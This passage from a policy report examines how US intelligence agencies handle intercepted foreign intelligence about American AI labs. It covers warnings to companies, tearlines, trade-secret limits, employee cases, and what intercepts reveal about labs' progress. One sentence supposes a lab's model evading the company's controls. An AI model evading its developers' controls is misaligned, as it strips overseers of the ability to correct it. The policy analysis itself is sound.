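An agent who knows the name may still not be allowed to call Company A. When the NSA gave Bolton a name, it told him to take no further action without its approval, and the agent would probably need similar approval. The agent also needs wording that does not reveal how the NSA got the list.

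Intelligence agencies call such a text a tearline, after the line along which readers could tear a paper report. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets the rules. A tearline gives the substance of a secret report but leaves out sensitive sources, methods and operational details. Reports about threats should generally include one. If the report on message 3 does not, the FBI can request one, stating who will receive it and why. The FBI can suggest the wording, but the NSA has to approve it.

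The NSA should generally answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. An urgent request must involve an imminent or immediate threat to US persons or to the country. Because Company A is a US person, a plan to use its stolen logins that night should qualify. If the NSA refuses, it must give a reason. The FBI can appeal to the NSA's director and then take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

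The classified report might state that a particular hacker emailed the list to a colleague on 3 March from a particular account. The tearline for Company A could omit those details and state that a foreign state group has working logins for the company's network, list the usernames, and advise the company to look for unfamiliar sign-ins since February.

Company A's response could still reveal the source. If forty-one companies reset exactly the listed passwords on the same afternoon, the hackers would probably realise that someone had read their message. The FBI could ask each company to reset every employee's password, which would conceal which passwords were on the list but cause more disruption. It could also spread the warnings over several days, but the hackers might use the remaining logins in the meantime.

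### What the company is not told

Company A would usually learn that it is at risk and what to do about it, but not whose message the NSA intercepted or which other companies are on the list. No one would be required to tell it that the NSA also holds the two officials' conversation about its unreleased model, or that an export-control official has asked for its name.

ODNI lets agencies omit several categories of information from a tearline, including counterintelligence information, information that a foreign government supplied on restrictive terms, and "sensitive compartmented information", a class of secrets with extra access controls that covers much of signals intelligence. These exceptions are broad enough to let the NSA release very little about most intercepts.

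A short warning can be hard to use. If an agency has not yet evaluated a threat against a specific US person or target, its unclassified tearline must at least describe the source's credibility as "potentially credible" or "undetermined". Company A might stop a valuable training run for a week because of a credible warning, but would hesitate to stop it for an undetermined one. An employee with a security clearance might hear more from the FBI, but could not repeat the classified parts to the engineers who have to fix the problem.

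### Warnings that the government has described

In a case the President's Intelligence Advisory Board described in July 2023, the FBI was receiving the messages of foreign state hackers and saw them scanning American systems for weak points, but did not know which systems they had broken into. FBI staff searched the data for identifiers connected with US network infrastructure and found that a small number had exchanged large amounts of data with the hackers. The FBI then warned the network operators. The board gives no date for the case, and the published version does not show what kind of systems the hackers were scanning.

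In the largest known search for potential victims, the FBI ran 1.9 million US person queries in batches during a single cybersecurity investigation in 2021. The board does not state how many victims the FBI found or warned. There is also no published count of how many of the organisations unmasked from the large 2023 report on critical infrastructure received a warning.

The board's closest example to the case of an AI lab is hypothetical. A CIA officer reads a foreign contact's emails and finds mention of an advanced technology that only one US company makes and that would greatly help an adversary's military. The officer searches the emails for the company's name to find out how the adversary plans to get the technology. According to the board, the CIA would share such a plan with the FBI so that the FBI could warn the company. An agency could follow the same steps if a foreign ministry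 discussed stealing Company A's model.

These accounts show that warnings based on Section 702 have reached American organisations, but no publicly known case involves an AI developer. The board was arguing for renewing Section 702, so it had reason to choose its best cases. But Sharon Bradford Franklin, who chaired PCLOB and was more critical of the programme, also counted searches for victims among the FBI's strongest examples. In a statement in PCLOB's 2023 report, quoted by the Brennan Center, she disputed only the claim that requiring court approval would prevent these searches, since the FBI could likely show probable cause or use an exception.

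### Whether agencies have a duty to warn

Intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people about threats to their lives, but not to warn companies about the theft of their secrets. The duty comes from Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in July 2015. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), the duty applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping.

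The directive covers violence directed at a "place of business". An agency that learned of a plan to bomb Company A's data centre while staff were inside would have a duty to warn. It would have no such duty if the same group planned to copy the company's model from that data centre without hurting anyone.

Even when lives are at risk, an agency can waive the duty to warn if a warning would unduly endanger its staff, sources or operations. It can also warn the victim anonymously. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a CIA team in northern Iraq in 1995 posed as State Department staff when it told an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him.

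PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials* reproduces a more recent statute, 50 U.S.C. 3374. Under this statute, an agency that warns a US person inside the country under Directive 191 must immediately tell the FBI's director, who must keep a record. The statute uses the directive's definition of the duty to warn, so it does not extend that duty to stolen trade secrets.

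The government's commitment to warn targets is weaker for hacking. In 2013, President Obama's Executive Order 13636 directed agencies to produce unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets and to deliver them to those targets quickly. The order also required agencies to protect their sources, and it gave companies no right to a warning. So if the NSA learns that hackers have copied Company A's model, officials decide whether telling the company is worth the risk to the source.

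Extending Directive 191 to theft would be difficult, because the number of companies that foreign hackers attack far exceeds the number of people that foreign governments plot to kill. A more modest reform would require agencies to record why they decided not to warn a company. An inspector general could then check whether the agency had a source to protect or had neglected to give a warning.

### Channels between the agencies and AI companies

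The FBI can contact an AI company directly, as it would any other victim. The government has also created or promised several bodies for AI security, but none is publicly known to pass intercepted warnings to individual labs.

The NSA's AI Security Center is one existing channel. It publishes general advice, and HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes one example, guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The center may also warn labs privately, since both sides would have reason to keep such warnings quiet.

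An information-sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets companies in an industry share threat information with each other and the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI ISAC. The plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's AI standards center, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Seven months later a CISA official, Nick Andersen, said only that there was an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There is no public sign that the center has opened since.

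IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information sharing and analysis center, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for the quicker solution of using existing centers. The delay strengthens its case because an existing center already has members, staff and rules about who may see what.

A different body did begin work in 2026. An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and others. The White House announced the group in mid-July. Its members share details of software flaws that advanced AI systems have found, so that banks, hospitals and energy companies can fix them without duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination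 Group, White House Says* (2026). The NSA could conceivably use these contacts to warn an AI company about spies, but the White House has not announced that as a purpose of the group.

In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, as quoted in Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). It started work that month by telling AI labs to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

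Clayton's role could help a warning from an intercept reach a lab faster, because he can settle a dispute over a tearline and has regular contact with the companies. But his task force also makes demands of those companies, so its staff are among the officials who might misuse an unmasked name. CISA has more experience working with private companies on cyber-defence, but it has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

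Most of the published procedures cover information that companies give the government. In January 2025, CISA released a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI security incidents and vulnerabilities, which also explains what the agency does with the information it receives (CISA, 2025). The TRAINS Taskforce brings together the NSA and other agencies to test AI models for national security risks, but a developer does not learn from these tests who is trying to steal its model. The taskforce was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

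Legal protection for companies that share information matters even when the government contacts them first. After warning Company A, the FBI would want its sign-in records to see what the hackers had done, and the company's lawyers would ask whether handing over the records could lead to a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share such information, was close to expiring in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also replaced its council for confidential talks with industry. The new council lacks the liability protections that companies valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

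One proposal is to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this would give the industry access to a range of federal services. It would also give AI companies an obvious agency to call, but it would not by itself oblige the NSA to release more of what it knows.

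### When a warning would reveal a rival's secrets

Suppose the hackers have already stolen notes on an unreleased training method from Company B, a competitor of Company A. An intercepted message shows that they plan to search Company A's network for similar notes. The most useful warning would specify which files Company A should protect, but describing those files could reveal what Company B is working on.

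Masking Company B's name would not solve the problem, because the description might save Company A months of research even if Company A could not guess the name from it.

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets, or confidential information about a company's processes or operations, that they learn through their work. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs. On a plain reading, the law covers Company B's secrets in an intercepted message, because it is not limited to information that companies submit to the government.

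The act allows disclosures that are "authorized by law". Officials might argue that court-approved rules for sharing Section 702 information provide that authority. But permission to warn Company A about hackers would not obviously include permission to explain Company B's method, if the FBI could give a useful warning without explaining it. Company B would also struggle to enforce the act. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the act directly. They can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose, but Company B could not do that if it never learned of the warning.

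Separately, Executive Order 14086 bars agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets to help American companies compete. Agencies may collect such information only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board recommended writing the order's limits into Section 702, where a later president could not remove them without Congress.

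This policy covers foreign companies' secrets, so it would not protect Company B. It matters more when the surveillance target is the victim's foreign competitor. Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign developer's plan to copy Company A's model, along with the developer's own design for a cheaper AI chip. The NSA could lawfully have collected both for national security reasons. The FBI could tell Company A about the copying, but the chip design would not help Company A defend itself and would mainly help it compete. The order restricts the purpose of collection and does not explicitly settle what officials may later share, but giving Company A the design would defeat the policy's aim.

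Company A could argue that the government should share everything that might help it stop a theft, because losing an advanced model to a hostile state would harm the whole country. Company B could reply that its secret has already been stolen once and should not also be given to a competitor. Company B has the better argument whenever a narrower warning would work. For example, the FBI could give Company A the hackers' internet addresses and the accounts they plan to use, and advise it to protect all its research notes.

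If Company A needs to know more, the FBI can ask Company B for permission. Asking would take time and might reveal to Company B that a rival is in danger, but Company B needs a warning about its own theft anyway. The June 2026 order's voluntary scheme for government access to unreleased models already requires confidentiality and intellectual property protections, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The labs could also agree in advance on what the FBI may tell their competitors after an attack.

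### When the warning concerns an employee

The engineer in message 2 may have ignored the recruiter's email, replied in good faith, or agreed to steal files. The FBI has to find out which before it decides whom to tell.

The President's Intelligence Advisory Board describes how the FBI responds to Chinese intelligence officers, who may contact hundreds of Americans. An officer might pose as an academic and ask someone to write a "white paper" containing non-public information, or to give a talk at a Chinese university. FBI agents search their databases for each person who appears in the officer's messages. People who do not realise whom they are dealing with may get a "defensive briefing", in which the FBI explains the danger. If someone is already working for the foreign intelligence service, the FBI opens an investigation and may seek a court order to monitor them.

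In a 2021 case, the FBI confirmed that an American was in contact with another country's intelligence officers without knowing that the officers were targeting him or her. The bureau then obtained important intelligence about that country's attempts to get information related to weapons of mass destruction. It might not have done so if it had treated the person as a suspect from the start, or if an employer had dismissed them after a careless warning.

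If the engineer is a suspect, investigators have good reason not to tell Company A. A manager who suddenly blocked the engineer's access could alert the engineer and the recruiter, who might then destroy evidence. But if the FBI waits, the engineer could copy the model. A reasonable compromise would be to tell one or two trusted people at Company A, who could quietly limit what the engineer can download. The FBI should intervene sooner if the engineer can access the model weights, because it cannot undo the loss once a foreign state has a copy.

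A warning can also harm innocent staff. If the FBI gives Company A the engineer's name, the company may take the engineer off sensitive work even though the only evidence is an unwanted email. If the FBI protects the engineer's privacy by warning only that a particular country is recruiting AI researchers, managers may start to distrust everyone from that country, which could be dozens of people.

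Federal law forbids employers to dismiss or demote people because of their national origin. Nationality can still matter, because export rules sometimes require a company to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with certain foreign employees. Executive Order 14086 bars collecting intelligence to disadvantage people because of their ethnicity or race, but it does not govern what Company A does after a warning.

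The same worry arose over the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme begun in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. Academics and civil rights groups said it encouraged suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent. When the department ended the programme in 2022, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had seen no sign of biased decisions but accepted that the programme had helped create a harmful perception of bias. Supporters of strong warnings can fairly answer that foreign recruitment is real, as Linwei Ding's conviction shows, and that companies cannot guard against a danger they have not been told about.

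The FBI can describe the danger without pointing to a nationality. It could brief the engineer privately and give Company A a warning to share with all its staff about the recruiter's methods, such as paid white papers and invitations to speak abroad. If the engineer has done nothing wrong, Company A does not need the engineer's name. If the FBI has evidence that the engineer copied files, the company can restrict the engineer's access because of that conduct, as it would for an employee from any country.

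## What incidental collection can tell the government about a domestic AI lab's progress

US intelligence agencies may not spy on Company A to find out how good its next model is. But a foreign government may be trying to find out the same thing, and the agencies may spy on the foreign government. Someone could therefore argue that foreign intelligence gives Washington a view inside American AI labs:

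1. Foreign states watch the labs closely.
2. US agencies intercept some of what those states learn.
3. The rules let the agencies keep the information when it is foreign intelligence.
4. Officials who need the lab's name can get it.

Each statement is true at least some of the time, but the argument holds only if all four are true of the same piece of information. Nobody has published the actual odds, but if, for illustration, each step succeeded half the time, only one fact in sixteen would reach an official with Company A's name attached, and that fact could still be wrong.

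### What foreign states look for

*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the NSA said on 8 December 2026 that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the labs' "models, research, and people". *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that China's main civilian spy agency would now be looking at the companies with the most advanced models.

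Foreign states look for what they can use, which may not be a lab's most important work. Suppose Company A is building a coding model for release in the spring and an internal system that automates the company's research. Foreign developers want to copy the coding model, and foreign customers ask about it. Almost nobody outside the company knows about the research system. Officials who relied on intercepts could read a dozen reports about the coding model and none about the research system, which matters more.

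*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that labs already use some models internally long before release, and may have good commercial reasons to keep their best future models to themselves. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute in the summer of 2026, estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones early that year. A foreign state could learn about an unreleased model from hackers or a source on the lab's staff. Distillers account for much of the public evidence of foreign activity, but they see only what customers see.

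David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, raised a related problem with the House Intelligence Committee. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he says Washington has "no systematic mechanism" for recognising when a start-up's technology becomes strategically important, and asks how it could do so before Beijing does. Incidental collection cannot solve this, because it reveals an American company only after a foreign target has taken an interest in it.

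### How far to trust a foreign account

The agencies also miss a lot. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as a surprise from which US intelligence should learn. The public was surprised, but analysts with classified information may not have been. If they were, they missed progress at a foreign company they could lawfully target, and they would find it much harder to follow an American company through other people's messages.

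When an agency does intercept a foreign account of a lab's progress, the account may be out of date. An engineer at Company A might describe a model to a friend abroad in January, the friend might tell a ministry in March, and the NSA might translate the ministry's message in April. If internal models are only about two months ahead of released ones, Company A's customers could already be using the model by then.

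An intercepted account of a lab's progress may also be wrong. A foreign official could hear that Company A's model had broken into a test network, but not that engineers had given it the password. Foreign targets may exaggerate, and several may repeat the same rumour, so multiple intercepts can have a single unreliable source.

A foreign intelligence service that suspected the NSA of reading its messages could plant a false one. It might write that Company A was hiding a dangerous model, hoping the US government would restrict the company. No such case involving an AI lab is publicly known, but a successful deception would be unlikely to become public.

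### Why analysts cannot follow up

Analysts normally check a doubtful report by collecting more intelligence. If the report concerned a foreign developer, the NSA could target several of its engineers and compare what they wrote. It cannot do this to Company A, either directly or by reverse targeting. It can only keep monitoring the officials who mentioned the model, if it still has a foreign intelligence reason to do so.

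The "necessary to" test removes more information. A plan to steal Company A's model passes the test much more easily than news that the company has finished training one, so reports will tend to cover threats to the labs and leave out ordinary news about their progress.

The definition of foreign intelligence fits some of the most serious risks especially poorly. If Company A's model started evading the company's controls with no foreign power involved, the government would badly want to know. But that fact alone would be hard to classify as foreign intelligence, which is defined in terms of foreign powers, their agents and international threats.

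Getting the company's name is the easiest step, since agencies approved about 94 percent of the unmasking requests they received in 2025. But the name only identifies which company the foreigners were discussing, and does not make what they said about it more accurate.

### Foreign beliefs, break-ins and capabilities

An intercept's usefulness depends on the question officials want to answer, such as what a foreign state believes about Company A, whether anyone has compromised the company, or what its model can do.

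Intercepts are often the best available evidence of what a foreign state believes, and even a false belief is worth knowing about. If a defence ministry wrongly expects Company A's model to break its military codes by summer, it may rush to replace them or try to sabotage the company. Working out who holds the belief is harder. Two science officials may disagree with their minister, who may not have read their report.

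An intercept can also be strong evidence that someone has compromised a lab, because the lab can test whether a stolen password works or whether a stolen file matches one of its own.

Finding no such intercept is much weaker evidence that the lab is safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a foreign state has broken into Company A, and that the agencies would detect 30 percent of such break-ins. If the agencies find nothing, the chance falls only to about 15 percent. Finding nothing would be very reassuring only if the agencies could detect most break-ins.

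Intercepts are least useful for showing what a model can do, because most foreign officials who discuss an unreleased model have never used it. The main exception is when hackers steal a lab's data. If they email each other Company A's internal test results, the NSA may read the company's own account of its progress. Because these intercepts depend on theft, the government would learn most about the labs with the worst security.

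Even stolen test results would cover only what Company A chose to test. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that standard tests often miss important capabilities. Someone usually has to run a model to find out whether it can break into a power company's network.

### Reports from allied services

American rules do not bind allied intelligence services in the same way. A French service follows French law, which has no special category for US persons, so it may treat Company A like any other foreign company. It might intercept the company's emails to a customer in Paris and offer the NSA a report on them.

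Executive Order 12333 partly addresses this. Section 2.12 (in the Federation of American Scientists' copy) bars intelligence agencies from taking part in activities the order forbids, or asking anyone else to do them. The NSA therefore could not ask the French service to tap Company A's California offices for news of its training runs, because section 2.3(b) would forbid the NSA to do that itself.

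Section 2.12 covers requests, so it does not stop the NSA from accepting a report that an ally volunteers. It also applies only to activities the order forbids, so it may not cover reverse targeting, which is banned by FISA. This second gap probably gives the NSA little extra freedom, because a court could well treat surveillance the NSA requested as the agency's own.

A hint would be harder to judge. Suppose the NSA tells its allies that it would welcome any information about progress in advanced AI, wherever it occurs. It has not asked anyone to collect on Company A, but an ally with access to the company's emails could guess that the NSA would welcome reports on them. An inspector might check whether reports about American labs began arriving soon afterwards.

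The Defense Department's intelligence manual treats volunteered information as collected, so the manual's limits on keeping and sharing US person information would apply to a volunteered report. FISA's minimization procedures would not apply, because the information did not come from FISA collection.

Allied intelligence services probably add little to what the US government knows about American AI labs. A service that had spied on a leading American company would have a strong reason to hide it from the US government. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US intelligence partners, are widely understood to avoid targeting Americans, though how far this custom protects companies is not public. Allies can more easily share what third countries think about the labs, but those accounts may be as late or mistaken as the ones the NSA intercepts. There is no public record of an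 allied report on an American AI lab's progress.

### Whether the government should see more

Several analysts want the government to know more about the labs. The America First Policy Institute argues that a new model can affect national security as soon as a company has trained it, so officials should not have to wait until release to learn that it exists. A foreign state that stole a model the government had never seen could have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. The institute suggests extending the government's voluntary testing scheme to internal models, requiring companies to provide access to them, or having companies report regularly on what the models can do.

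In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) propose a quarterly survey of the leading labs under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information about the country's industrial capacity and keep it confidential. The survey would also cover models that the labs use only internally. *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025), by SCSP, a think tank that studies technological competition, recommends regular comparisons of American and foreign technology that draw on what private companies know. Intercepts could supply much of the information about foreign technology for such a comparison, but very little about American technology.

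Feith wants the intelligence agencies to lead in identifying strategically important private companies and working out how China is targeting them. His proposal would give the agencies a bigger role in studying American companies than the others would, but its purpose is to protect those companies. Defense One reported that H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, similarly complained at the July hearing that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind".

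These proposals rely on companies to cooperate, answer questions or hand over their models, and none would let the agencies intercept the labs' communications. The government could therefore learn far more about the labs without weakening the ban on targeting them.

Hardly anyone has argued publicly that intelligence agencies should remain ignorant of the labs. Guariglia (2026) comes closest in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, where he questions whether the intelligence agencies and the military are meeting their transparency and civil liberties obligations as they rapidly adopt AI. His main concern is how the agencies use AI, but it is also a reason for caution about closer ties between the agencies and the labs. An AI company holds its users' private conversations as well as its own research, and the public cannot easily check what a secret agency does with access to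 them.

Other critics object to how the government assesses models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the classified standard for the most capable models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres review the assessments. Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) describes similar worries among technology companies and policy groups, as well as an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies.

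Giving the job to a civilian agency would help only if the agency were independent. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). A White House adviser who could not justify unmasking Company A's name might then learn about the company's model from the people who test it.

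The critics make a good case for outside checks and for limits on what officials may do with a lab's secrets, but they have not shown that the government would be better off not knowing what the most capable models can do.

### Asking the labs directly

In the most important case made public in 2026, the government learned about the labs' progress from the labs themselves. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Two unnamed people told Reuters that all three later paused such work at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

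An intercept might have produced a foreign official's rumour that American labs were working on codes, but the labs themselves could explain what they had found, answer questions and agree to stop. Intercepts would be more useful for detecting theft. Some intelligence officials feared China could steal the research, and Chinese hackers' messages might be the first sign that it had.

The government also has a formal, voluntary scheme for testing models. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They can also ask whether a model still under development is covered. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Separately, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington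 Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Testers who can run a model will learn much more about its abilities than analysts reading what foreigners say about it.

These arrangements depend on what the labs choose to show. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, predicted that voluntary sharing would probably not be enough as the companies came to have more to lose from transparency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone until the department eased the controls. Axios' *Global AI wars* (2026) suggested that labs might now hesitate to show off their best models for fear of further intervention.

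It is unclear how much the government already sees. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The America First Policy Institute's claim that undisclosed models were "entirely unknown" to the government now looks too broad. But the institute also wrote that the government had no visibility into some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which had never released a model, and VandeHei's account does not contradict that.

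Mandatory reporting could cover models that a company never plans to release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before they train a frontier model, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety test results. *The Closing Window* would add incident reporting and whistleblower protection. California has already passed SB 53, which requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

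The NSA is considering a narrower requirement that it see any significant AI code-breaking findings first, but Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not establish whether this would be a formal rule. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that companies and independent experts say controls on such research would damage national security. The NSA denies that it is slowing the technology and told Lotz it is working with the labs to defend them.

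A lab's reports to the government can also be incomplete, because the lab cannot report a theft it has not noticed and may play down a result that could bring new restrictions. An intercept can help with both problems. If a foreign official describes an ability that Company A left out of its reports, the government has a reason to ask about it. It could ask every major lab the same question so that Company A would not learn that an intercept prompted it.
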